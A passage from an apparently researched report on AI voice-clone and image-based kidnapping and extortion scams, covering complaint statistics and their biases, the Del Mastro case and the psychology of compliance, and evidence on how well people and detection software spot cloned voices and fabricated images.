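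The safest way to cite the figure is therefore as losses to distress scams, an unknown part of which involved AI. Adding it to the $2.9 million for extortion wouldn't give a total for cloned voices, because most of that extortion probably involved no voice.

### Correcting for missed and mistaken reports

The count of AI-related complaints can be too low because victims often don't notice AI. A family that pays after seeing an altered photograph, and never learns how the criminals made it, has no reason to mention AI to the FBI. The count can also be too high, because people who have read about voice cloning may blame it for a call made by a human actor.

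The FBI considers only the first problem. It argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the same gap would appear if the criminals behind most of the other losses had not used AI.

A simple formula can correct for both errors. Let recognition be the share of victims of AI extortion who mention AI in their complaint, and let false attribution be the share of other extortion victims who mention it anyway. The complaints that mention AI then come from both groups:

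reported share = true share × recognition + (1 − true share) × false attribution

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share − false attribution) / (recognition − false attribution)

The reported share is 2.0%, but nobody has measured the other two inputs for extortion, so any values for them are assumptions. If 20% of victims of AI extortion mention AI and 1% of other victims do, the true share is (2.0 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 5%.

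Of the 89,129 complaints, about 4,590 would have involved AI, and about 920 of those victims would have said so. Another 845 people would have mentioned AI when the criminals had not used it. Nearly half of the complaints that mentioned AI would be mistaken, but the FBI's count would still be far below the real number. Many false reports of AI therefore don't prove that the FBI's count is too high.

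If the false attribution rate is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to about zero, because mistaken reports alone would produce around 1,780 complaints, slightly more than IC3 received. The table shows the estimated true share under other assumptions.

| Assumed recognition | No false attribution | 0.5% false attribution | 1% false attribution | 2% false attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 16% | 11% | About 0% |
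| 20% | 10% | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% | 2% | About 0% |

The estimates range from zero to a fifth of all extortion complaints, and small changes in the assumed rate of false attribution affect them most. The data cap that rate at the reported 2.0% across the whole category, as long as victims of AI extortion are more likely than others to mention AI.

That limit doesn't apply to kidnapping calls by themselves. If, for illustration, 1,000 of the extortion complaints were about such calls and half of the victims wrongly blamed AI, they would add 500 complaints, only 0.6% of the category. Victims' ability to recognize AI must also differ greatly between schemes, since the target of a fabricated nude knows it is fake and a parent who hears a cloned voice may not. The 1,764 complaints are therefore likely to include a fair share of the blackmail with fabricated images and to be much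 less reliable about voices, a difference that a single correction for all extortion hides.

Investigators could replace the assumptions with measurements by taking a random sample of extortion complaints, including ones that don't mention AI, and determining how the criminals made the material in each. This would be easier for images, which victims often still have, than for unrecorded calls.

### What surveys add

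Surveys can reach victims who never reported the scam. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. Gallup ran the study with the Stop Scams Alliance, and banks, technology firms and telecommunications companies helped fund it. Of the adults surveyed, 472 said they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025, and 12% of those 472 said the scam included AI or a deepfake.

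Gallup's figure is more than five times the 2.2% of all IC3 complaints that mention AI. Part of the difference arises because Gallup asked directly about AI, which prompts people to consider it, whereas IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if AI comes up in it. The two also cover different events. Gallup asked only about scams in which the victim lost money, and only about the costliest one in each household. IC3 also takes complaints from people who lost nothing, and its largest category is phishing and spoofing, where only 0.4% of complaints mention AI.

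Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, so its 12% is no better as a measure of actual use. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, so the share of victims who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. Most importantly, the figure covers scams of every kind, including fake shops and investment offers, and AI could have written the messages or built the website. It therefore isn't evidence that 12% of kidnapping calls use cloned voices. The survey also covers only people who lost money, which leaves out parents who discovered the lie before paying, as in the two best-known American voice cases.

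The survey is more useful on how many cases never reach the authorities. Victims reported 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. The share reported to federal law enforcement, which includes the FBI, was 7%. Among victims who reported to nobody, 75% thought it wouldn't help them get their money back and 58% were unsure where to report. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave a higher figure from another 2026 poll, in which 15% of scam victims had told federal law enforcement.

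Dividing the FBI's 1,764 complaints by 15% or 7% would give about 12,000 or 25,000 cases, but neither estimate is sound. Both polls were about scams in general, and people facing sexual blackmail have reasons to stay silent that people cheated by a fake shop don't. Some also refuse to pay, and Gallup's figures don't measure how often those people complain. Gallup also found that victims reported 3% of losses under $125 to federal authorities, compared with 20% of losses of $2,000 or more, so average losses are probably higher in official complaints than in unreported cases.

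The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, did scale up the FBI's losses. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it put the true cost of online crime at over seven times what victims reported, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI figure is about seven times the FBI's $893 million, so the group seems to have used the same multiplier for AI as for everything else. This accounts for unreported crime but also multiplies the errors about AI by seven.

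### Police figures outside the United States

In July 2026, a Hong Kong legislator asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved AI-generated material. The government's written reply, *LCQ11* (2026), gave only the total for all blackmail, 2,143 cases from January 2025 to May 2026. The government said the police keep no breakdown because AI is a tool for committing blackmail and not a separate crime.

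Two days earlier, legislators had discussed the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), which states that police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026 and no deepfake-related scams. But the paper lists internet blackmail, with 364 cases, separately from internet deception. The police don't track AI use in blackmail, so the zero doesn't rule out that blackmailers in Hong Kong used fabricated images.

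Earlier figures from Hong Kong show why growth rates need a starting number. In June 2024, a legislator's question in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams within a year. That month, security chief Chris Tang counted three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. In the first, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans. The study's figure and the police count probably covered different things, and with totals as low as Tang's, a handful of extra cases would amount to a tenfold rise.

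Police figures for staged kidnappings are also small. Lo reported that Hong Kong police received 164 reports of criminals posing as mainland Chinese authorities in the first quarter of 2026, though that total is not a count of staged kidnappings. Mainland students were the victims in 42 of the cases, and one of those students staged her own abduction. Police in New South Wales had counted eight student cases in seven months before their 2020 warning. Neither force's figures show whether anyone used AI.

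In a warning closer to the American voice cases, South Korea's financial regulator said in February 2026 that fake child abductions by phone were increasing and that criminals were using AI to manipulate the sound of a child, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mom, a Drunk Man Hit Me*. National police figures obtained by The Financial News (2025) cover all voice phishing, or fraud by phone. They show 18,746 cases from January to September 2025, with losses of 986.7 billion won. Fake abductions are only one form of voice phishing, so the number reported must be lower than this total, but the figures don't show by how much.

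Hong Kong could easily overcome its reason for not counting AI by adopting IC3's method. IC3 staff can add an AI label to any type of crime, so they can record the tool without creating a new offence. The label would be far more informative if staff also recorded who concluded that the criminals used AI, and whether that person had examined a device, a saved file or only the victim's account.

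## Why people obey a false kidnapping call

On 14 May 2026, a man with a local number called Deborah Del Mastro, a retired musician in Martinez, California. Over the next five and a half hours, she and her husband wired $5,400 to Mexico, everything in their savings and checking accounts, to free a daughter who was at work the whole time. *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her written testimony to the US Senate's aging committee, describes the call in enough detail to show how the caller kept her obedient. The only public evidence that AI made the voice she heard is her memory of it, so the case belongs with DeStefano's at the bottom of the evidence scale.

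### A question about panic attacks

The man told Del Mastro he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Then a woman came on the line, sobbing and saying she was sorry, and Del Mastro recognised the voice as her 37-year-old daughter Sarah's. The man returned and said that Sarah had seen a cocaine deal and that his boss ran a Mexican cartel. He wanted $20,000 and said the cartel would otherwise kill or sell her.

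Because the question came before the voice, Del Mastro already had an explanation for anything strange in it. Expectation affects whom people think they hear. In *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity*, Warnke and de Ruiter (2023) played 60 people pairs of short remarks and asked whether one person or two had spoken. Each pair was spoken by a single person. When the second remark continued the first ("We just moved into a new house", then "Come by"), listeners heard one speaker 82% of the time. When it sounded like somebody else's reply ("Where?"), the figure fell to 61%. The difference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the words, which suggests that meaning caused it. The experiment supports the general mechanism more than a deceived parent's particular mistake, because the listeners heard one voice as two, while the parent hears two voices as one.

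A test with celebrity impersonators comes closer to that mistake. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, listeners did better than chance overall, but they accepted four of the twelve impersonators as the real person more than half the time. The impersonators had chosen words that suited their targets, which may have made them more believable. A kidnapping caller can use a line like "Mom, I'm so sorry," which suits almost anyone's daughter.

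Fear was the first pressure on Del Mastro, and it also affects judgement. Psychologists have long argued that strong emotion draws attention to whatever seems most urgent and away from signs of deception. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested part of this idea on 231 people. They rigged a computer game so that some players gradually lost money while hearing booing, others gradually won money while hearing applause, and a calm group had little at stake. Everyone then rated misleading advertisements. Among players who felt the intended emotion, both the winners and the losers were more willing than the calm group to buy the advertised products.

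That restriction weakens the result, because people who are easily upset by a game may differ from the rest in other ways. Losing 50 cents to a buzzer is also very different from hearing a daughter beg. For a parent on such a call, paying is the cautious choice, and Kircanski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fear made people more pessimistic about risk and less willing to take chances.

### Silence, errands and an open line

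The caller then isolated her. She told Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, that the caller asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak, and ordered her to get dressed and leave. On her way out she mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband, Paul Cicco. He could tell that something serious had happened but not what it was, so although he was free to call Sarah, he didn't know there was a reason to.

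The caller also told Del Mastro to bring a phone charger, saying that if they lost touch she would never see her daughter again. She would have had to hang up to call Sarah on that phone, and he had made it seem that hanging up would get Sarah killed.

The caller then sent Del Mastro on a series of errands. She wired $2,000 from a Walmart, photographed the receipt and texted it to him. He claimed the transfer had gone wrong and told her to send it again, which she couldn't afford, and then he wanted another $500. In her panic she had locked her keys in the car, so her husband had to fetch her. One shop couldn't send the $500, so she had to find another. Each errand had a deadline because the boss would supposedly hurt Sarah if the money was late.

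Experiments on attention suggest why busy people miss things, though none involved a ransom. Scientific American's *Hey, Did You Hear?* describes work by Macdonald and Lavie, who found that people making a difficult visual judgement failed to hear a sound more often than people making an easy one. The effect was weaker but still present when both groups did the same kind of task. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites experiments in which students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that set a time limit.

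People on the phone also pay little attention to who is speaking. The psychologist Kimberly Fenn and her colleagues interviewed volunteers by telephone and replaced the interviewer with another woman after the third question. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that one person in 16 noticed in the first experiment and one in 24 in the second. When the researchers warned people that the voice might change, nine of 12 noticed. The interviewers were strangers, and a mother presumably listens more closely to her own child. But few people noticed the change without a warning, and a mother who has just heard that her daughter is a hostage has little reason to wonder whose voice it is.

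Del Mastro believed the caller was watching her because he could hear her. He made her leave the phone on inside shops without talking to anyone, and whenever she went quiet he asked where she was and what was going on. Her answers and receipts were enough for him to follow her movements without anyone trailing the car.

Cases provide better evidence on isolation than these experiments do. Schildhorn called a relative and kept his money, while Mendelstein obeyed the order to take no other calls and paid. A companion helps only if they can check the story without the caller hearing. Del Mastro's husband joined her on the call, but the deception continued because he faced the same threats and order to be silent, and all he knew about Sarah came from the call and his frightened wife.

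About four hours in, after Cicco had sent $1,700, the caller let Del Mastro speak to "Sarah" again. On her fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, Del Mastro wrote that he dictated what she could say. The voice answered, "I'm so sorry, Mom, I love you." Because he had scripted her side, the reply could have been recorded in advance. The caller had told the couple he was doing them a favour because they were respectful. A second, harsher man then took over, and the couple sent their last $1,200.

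The callers finally said they had released Sarah at a Walmart in nearby Pittsburg. Del Mastro jumped out of the car, couldn't find her, and called her. Sarah answered quietly from work.

### How people pay while they still have doubts

Del Mastro told Quigley that she "didn't question it at all", but others, such as the cautious Mendelstein, may pay while they still have doubts. Their behaviour makes more sense as a decision under uncertainty. Assuming that payment would free the child, a parent has reason to pay whenever

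chance that the kidnapping is real × value of the child's safety > ransom

Suppose a parent would give up $1 million to save a child. Paying a $5,400 ransom is then worthwhile if the chance that the kidnapping is real exceeds 5,400 / 1,000,000, or about 0.5%. By this reasoning, even a parent who is 99% sure the call is a hoax should pay. The caller keeps the ransom low by taking whatever the family has, as he did when he came down from $20,000 and later settled for the couple's last $1,200.

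This calculation is flawed because it treats the probability that the kidnapping is real as fixed, when a call to the child could reduce it to zero. The caller therefore has to make checking seem as dangerous as refusing to pay. He does this with threats about what will happen if the parent hangs up, speaks to anyone else or goes silent. These threats work on parents who doubt the call as well as those who believe it, so a bad imitation of the child that leaves a parent half convinced may be enough.

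### What a cloned voice adds to a stranger's crying

Callers fooled people for years without cloned voices. Kushner lists a pastor in Memphis who believed strangers had his daughter, a man in Miami who thought he was ransoming his wife and baby, and a man in Missouri who feared for his elderly mother. Del Mastro believes the voice made the difference in her case. She wrote that if she hadn't heard it twice, she "may have had the intuition that something was wrong". She may be right about herself, but parents who heard the Mexican gangs' stock recording often didn't sense that anything was wrong.

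Research on screams helps explain why people mistake a stranger's scream for a relative's. Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2019), in *Do human screams permit individual recognition?*, played 104 volunteers, mostly students, pairs of screams and asked whether the same person had produced both. Listeners were right 73% of the time, excluding the easy pairs in which one scream was a stretched or shortened copy of the other, so screams carry some information about who is screaming. But when the screams came from two people of the same sex and similar age, listeners took them for one person 29% of the time, and they found women's screams harder to tell apart than men's.

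The listeners in that experiment were calm, wore headphones and heard the two screams two seconds apart. They knew none of the screamers, most of whom were actors, so the experiment didn't test whether people recognise someone they know. A parent has years of familiarity with their child's voice but has to compare the voice on the call with a memory, and may never have heard their grown child scream in terror.

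Distress can also make a voice harder to identify. Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024), in *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, recorded babies' cries of discomfort during bathing or dressing and their cries of pain during vaccination. They trained software to tell 18 of the babies apart. On average, it identified the right baby for 42% of discomfort cries but only 14% of pain cries, compared with about 6% by guessing. Adult voices may differ, but even familiar ones can be hard to recognise. *Flexible voices*, a research review, describes a study in which listeners heard 15 seconds of falsetto speech from people they knew and did little better than chance at recognising them.

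A voice clone probably helps the caller more when the supposed hostage speaks in whole sentences than when she only sobs. Longer recordings make famous voices easier to identify, according to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, so a stranger imitating the hostage is more likely to be caught the longer she talks. A good clone lets the caller risk more speech, or put the hostage on the phone again hours later, when the family has had time to grow suspicious.

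Kimberly Hyun, who studies marketing at the University of Cincinnati, also found that speakers were more persuasive when their timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness, was closer to that of the listener or of the average member of a large audience. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes how she compared entrepreneurs' voices with those of the investors they pitched to on the television show Shark Tank, analysed more than 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns, and ran four experiments with advertisements.

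Hyun told Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, that a relative's voice "can actually trick you through trust". That is plausible, but her study was about selling and voices similar to the listener's own. A mother who recognises her daughter's voice believes that her daughter is with a kidnapper, which goes well beyond the slight extra trust a buyer places in a seller whose voice they like.

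The FBI estimated that about one call in 100 succeeded with a stock recording. The estimate doesn't separate the reasons the other calls failed, so it can't be used to work out how much a cloned voice would help. A clone could multiply the gang's success if most people hung up because the voice was wrong, but even a perfect clone would win over few of them if most had no children or could see their children at the time.

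An experiment could test whether a cloned voice makes parents more likely to obey. Researchers would randomly assign consenting parents to hear the same emergency, in the same words over the phone, from a clone of their own child's voice, from a stranger of the same age and sex, or from a man who described it without playing a child's voice. They would then record whether each parent followed the instructions or tried to reach the child first. If parents obeyed the clone and the stranger equally often, the crying and the story would explain their obedience better than the child's own voice. Ethics would require a milder emergency, such as a lost wallet, which would make the results less applicable to parents in real terror.

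Call records from a gang that used both cloned and uncloned voices would show how people respond when they are terrified, but the gang would not have chosen at random which families heard a clone. It would probably save clones for families it had researched, and those families might have been more likely to pay anyway.

No published experiment appears to have compared how readily people obey a call with a cloned voice and one with a stranger's crying. Existing tests have people judge the sound. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) asked whether two clips came from the same person and whether a clip was real. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) had people sort human from AI voices in phone-fraud scripts, but neither study measured whether listeners would obey.

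### Whether older people are easier to fool

Virtual kidnappers need someone who loves the supposed hostage, and that person can be almost any age. Their victims have ranged from teenage students to parents of grown children, like Del Mastro. Distress scams often target grandparents, however, which encourages the belief that mainly old people fall for fake emergencies.

Studies of fraud in general don't support the belief that older people are more likely to fall for scams. Arshad reported that Gallup found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to them. Yang, Zhang and Yu concluded in *Age differences in trust and fraud* (2024) that research had reached no consensus. *Spot the Scam* (2026) raises the possibility that older people are more likely to report fraud.

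Some experiments do find differences in belief between older and younger people. In Kircanski and colleagues' study, participants aged 65 to 85 were more willing to buy the falsely advertised products than those aged 30 to 40, whichever game they had played. But strong emotion raised willingness by a similar amount in both groups. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* used emotional pleas, which are closer to a kidnapping call, and some came from murderers who were lying. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, but both age groups gave the liars similar amounts, about $31.

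A person's circumstances may matter more than age. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), a survey for the older Americans' organisation AARP, found that people who had lost money to a scam reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other respondents. However, the victims answered after their loss, and may have searched their memories harder for an explanation. None of these studies looked at kidnapping calls separately.

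### After the call

Del Mastro was relieved that Sarah was safe and furious about the money. Within weeks she wrote that she was "still not okay", and months after the call she told the Senate committee that she remained "completely traumatized", according to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). The family now share their locations by phone. Her accounts contain more anger and fear than shame. Researchers have documented shame better among victims of sextortion, and the research review *Sextortion* also reports suicides among those victims.

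Other people's reactions can add to the harm. When strangers doubt that a voice was cloned, as they did with the Illinois mother, a victim can easily think they are accusing her of inventing the call. Police told DeStefano, who had lost no money, that no crime had taken place. Martinez police did open an investigation for Del Mastro, who had lost money. A parent who pays nothing may have spent just as long believing that a child was about to die.

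These are individual accounts from people willing to speak in public, so they can't show how common lasting harm is. There appears to be no clinical study of people deceived by kidnapping hoaxes. Research on other kinds of extortion gives some reason to expect trauma. *Concern about the possibility of becoming a victim of extortion* cites a study of Latin American migrants at the US border in which adults travelling with children were extorted most often and reported significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Many other experiences could also have caused those migrants' symptoms.

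A closer parallel is a patient in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Urban Violence* who took part in hostage negotiations during the 33 days her boyfriend was held in a real kidnapping. The kidnappers never held her, but she began to feel different a few months afterwards, and her symptoms worsened when she worked as a screenwriter on a television programme about violence. If a hoax victim's symptoms can also take months to appear, someone who seems well a week after the call may still need help later.

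## Checking a voice, photo or video for fabrication

Someone who receives a supposed hostage's voice, photo or video can check it for signs of fabrication or run it through detection software. Both methods are often wrong, especially about voices. Even a correct result doesn't show whether anyone has been kidnapped, because audio that isn't AI-generated could come from a real kidnapper or from a hoaxer using a good actress.

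### Whose voice it is, and whether a person produced it

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using each person's responses to only two prompts. In one experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that any of the voices were artificial. The median listener judged the speaker to be the same in 83% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, 100% of pairs of real recordings of one person, and 11% of pairs of real recordings of two people with similar voices.

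Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones but also judged 33% of the real voices to be AI-generated, so they were less than twice as likely to give that verdict for a clone as for a real voice. A parent who thinks the voice on the phone sounds robotic therefore has only weak evidence that it is fake.

Clones did worse in a much larger test, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time. They accepted two separate real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, so about three-quarters of the clone rejections would probably have happened with a real recording too. When both clips came from the same recording, acceptance rose to 91%. A voice that sounds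 slightly wrong may therefore be the real person, recorded on a different day or microphone.

The same listeners mistook recordings of two different people for one person 26% of the time. Tang and Groh had matched these speakers by sex, age group and accent. A gang might choose an actress to play a daughter in a similar way.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave 50 British listeners a harder test. They made clones from about four minutes of clean speech per person and edited out glitches and breaths from both real and cloned clips. Listeners called 62% of the real voices human, and 58% of the clones. The researchers summarised this with a measure called sensitivity, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer:

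sensitivity = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means that listeners cannot tell the voices apart. These listeners averaged 0.10, which was not statistically different from zero, and another 50 people scored 0.13 in a repeat of the experiment. The percentages from Barrington and colleagues' test give a score of about 0.7, so performance depends heavily on how good the clones are and how carefully the clips are cleaned up.

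### Sixteen scam calls and 22 listeners

Most listening tests use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* used the openings of scam calls about a bank account, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Each of 22 people judged 16 clips, half of them AI-generated, and they got 132 of 352 judgements right, or 37.5%. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50% isn't a fair benchmark, though the researchers describe the result as worse than guessing. The sensitivity score is more informative. It was close to zero, which means listeners could barely tell the two kinds of clip apart.

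The experiment can show that convincing AI scam calls exist, but it had too few listeners and voices to show how often people in general would fall for them. All the clips came from two AI voices and two men recruited online. If those men happened to read stiffly, listeners would have taken them for machines, and the most common answer was in fact wrong for five of the eight human clips. It was also wrong for six of the eight AI clips, but neither result differed statistically from guessing when the researchers treated each clip as one observation. The AI voices were stock voices that imitated nobody, and no script involved a kidnapping.

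Nine of the 22 listeners had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme. They got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. This difference doesn't suggest a large benefit, but nine people are too few to judge such programmes by. Many listeners took pauses and fillers such as "um" as proof of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the AI scripts.

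A listener's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on the voices from Lavan and colleagues' experiment. Participants were right 54% of the time, and their confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. A smaller Spanish study found that confident listeners were more accurate. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it is still a reason for caution about cases like DeStefano's, in which the only evidence of a clone is the listener's certainty.

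### Do people recognise a clone of someone they know?

The listeners in most of these experiments had never met the speakers. Relatives know a person's voice far better, so they might notice errors that a stranger would miss. Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI* describes an informal test from about 2023 in which a journalist cloned his voice from 30 minutes of reading and sent his family 12 recorded paragraphs, five of them AI-generated. His wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law identified all 12 correctly, while his father got ten and his mother only five. Together, the six were right 88% of the time, compared with 54% for people who didn't know him well.

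That is encouraging, but it was one family, listening calmly to long passages that they knew might be fake, and cloning software has improved since. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies, in many of which people were right 60% to 80% of the time. One of the exceptions also tested a familiar voice, and participants detected the clone of a university professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

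Tests with celebrity voices suggest that knowing a voice makes little difference to spotting a fake, or may even make it harder. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 Spanish listeners were right about 76.7% of interview clips when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. But it cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy rose from about 50% for unfamiliar voices to 80% for familiar ones.

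CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family* describes preliminary results from 120 people, who identified 63% of the voice fakes of Donald Trump but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, who is less widely known. One listener concluded that a speaker must really be Trump because he sounded like an idiot. The researcher, Hope McVean, suggests that knowing a person can lead listeners to judge what was said and ignore the sound. However, the results cover only two speakers, so the gap could also exist because one clone was better than the other. McVean planned to test family members and friends next.

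People seem to notice a difference when a friend's voice is cloned. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. The ratings don't show whether friends could have identified the clones, and someone receiving a kidnapping call might not notice a slight dislike of the voice.

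The experiment closest to a real call is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which researchers staged scam calls between seven pairs of relatives or friends. They cloned one person's voice and used caller ID spoofing to make the call seem to come from that person's number. The combination was highly persuasive, but the study relied on participants' descriptions, and seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate. It also doesn't show how much the voice contributed, because the number was familiar too.

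None of these experiments measured how often terrified parents detect a clone of their own child's voice. Gohsen and colleagues tested mild distraction by having 30 people judge newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task. The task didn't generally make them less accurate, and watching related news footage even helped. But a memory task is much less distressing than a threat to kill someone's daughter, so this is weak evidence of how well a parent would judge a voice on the phone.

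### What practice does to listeners

Training can make people more suspicious without making them much better at spotting fakes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, had 30 Mandarin speakers judge sentences before and after about 12 minutes of listening to clips labelled "human" or "AI". Sensitivity to human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, a gain that could be due to chance. Listeners clearly became more likely to answer "AI", even for real speakers. Two-thirds of the labelled clips were artificial, so they may have learned to expect more fakes.

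The electrical activity recorded in the listeners' brains did differ between human and AI speech after the training, but not before. Longer practice might therefore teach people to use differences that their hearing already picks up, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the 2023 study *Warning*, half of the listeners heard five labelled fakes before the test. According to The Decoder's *Deepfake speech is getting too good, fooling a quarter of listeners*, the 529 participants spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing the examples improved accuracy by only 3.84% on average.

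It is also unclear what to teach people to listen for. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) mentions pitch, pauses, breath, audio quality and the bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t" as features people can hear. In Ivory and colleagues' test, listeners who paid more attention to breathing were slightly more accurate. But Lavan and colleagues had edited breaths out of those recordings, so it would be rash to tell families to listen for breathing.

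People who expect convincing fakes may start to doubt real relatives, including one who is calling from a stranger's phone after an accident. In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were voice clones, which sounded more real than the generic voices.

### How detection software works

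Developers train an audio detector on recordings labelled real or synthetic. The detector divides each recording into short slices and measures properties of the sound, such as how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Neural detectors learn during training which properties to measure. The detector combines the measurements into a score and classifies a clip as synthetic if its score is above a chosen cutoff.

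Lowering the cutoff catches more fakes but also flags more genuine audio as fake. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the cutoff where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. At an equal error rate of 10%, the detector misses one in ten fakes and flags one in ten genuine clips.

Checking whether a voice is cloned is different from speaker recognition, which compares a voice with known recordings of a person. A clone is made to match those recordings, so a match doesn't rule out cloning. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* argues that forensic laboratories need to determine whether a recording is cloned before they ask whose voice it is.

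### Compression, noise and unfamiliar generators

Phone networks and messaging apps use codecs, which shrink audio by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A detector may rely on some of that detail. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a simple classifier built from 36 measurements of speech and tested under seven codec conditions. Its equal error rate was 9.5% when the audio resembled its training data and 23.5% when the compression did not match.

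A reduced version of the classifier used only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the speaker's throat and mouth. Its error rate was 17.0% on clean audio and 22.9% on compressed audio. The full version did much better on clean audio but slightly worse on compressed audio, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little unless the test used phone-quality sound. Neural detectors are more accurate than this classifier, and the test recordings date from 2021, so its exact error rates shouldn't be applied to current detectors or voice clones.

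Newer codecs cause a different problem because they use a neural network to rebuild speech from a very compact description, much as a voice generator does, and can leave similar traces in a genuine recording. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to associate those traces with fakes could flag a real voice message. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that errors increased as codecs compressed the audio more. DAC and EnCodec mainly caused mistakes about genuine speech at low data rates, whereas X-Codec caused more mistakes about fakes. The same detector could therefore flag real speech or miss a fake, depending on which codec had processed the clip.

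Engineers can reduce these errors by including compressed versions of both real and fake speech in the training data. Kim and colleagues instead modified a codec to preserve the evidence that detectors use, which made several detectors more accurate. The modified codec would help families only if phone and messaging app companies adopted it.

Background noise can hide the traces of a generator or add patterns that weren't in the detector's training data. Short clips also give the software fewer slices of speech to average. If the slices were independent, a clip a quarter as long would have twice as much random variation in its average score. Real slices of speech aren't independent, but a few sobbed words are still a much weaker basis for a score than a minute of conversation. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* points out that forensic experts faced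 short, noisy and badly transmitted recordings long before voice cloning.

A detector may also miss a clone from a generator that wasn't in its training data, because the new generator may not leave the same traces. According to the forensic paper, reliable detection is largely unresolved for this reason. Many tests also use the ASVspoof collections, which are built largely on recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Good results on calm reading don't show how well a detector would work on screaming or sobbing, which sounds very different.

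Even detectors that work are of limited use during a call. Barrington and colleagues note that most detection tools analyse a recording afterwards. Some phones now have built-in scam detection, but a family that didn't record the call has nothing to submit to a detector later.

### Scars, tattoos and proportions

A family can compare the picture with photographs they know are real and look for the signs of fabrication in the FBI's December 2025 alert, which are missing scars or tattoos and wrong body proportions. The alert recommends taking a screenshot or recording whenever possible, which preserves a picture sent as a timed message. A timed message is a sign of pressure, but it doesn't by itself show that the picture is fake.

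Errors such as wrong proportions become rarer as image generators improve. A missing scar should remain a useful sign for longer, because it often means that the criminal had no photograph showing it, and no generator can reproduce a scar that doesn't appear in the source photographs. Good software can keep a scar that is visible in a public photograph, so the most useful marks to check are ones that the relative has never shown online.

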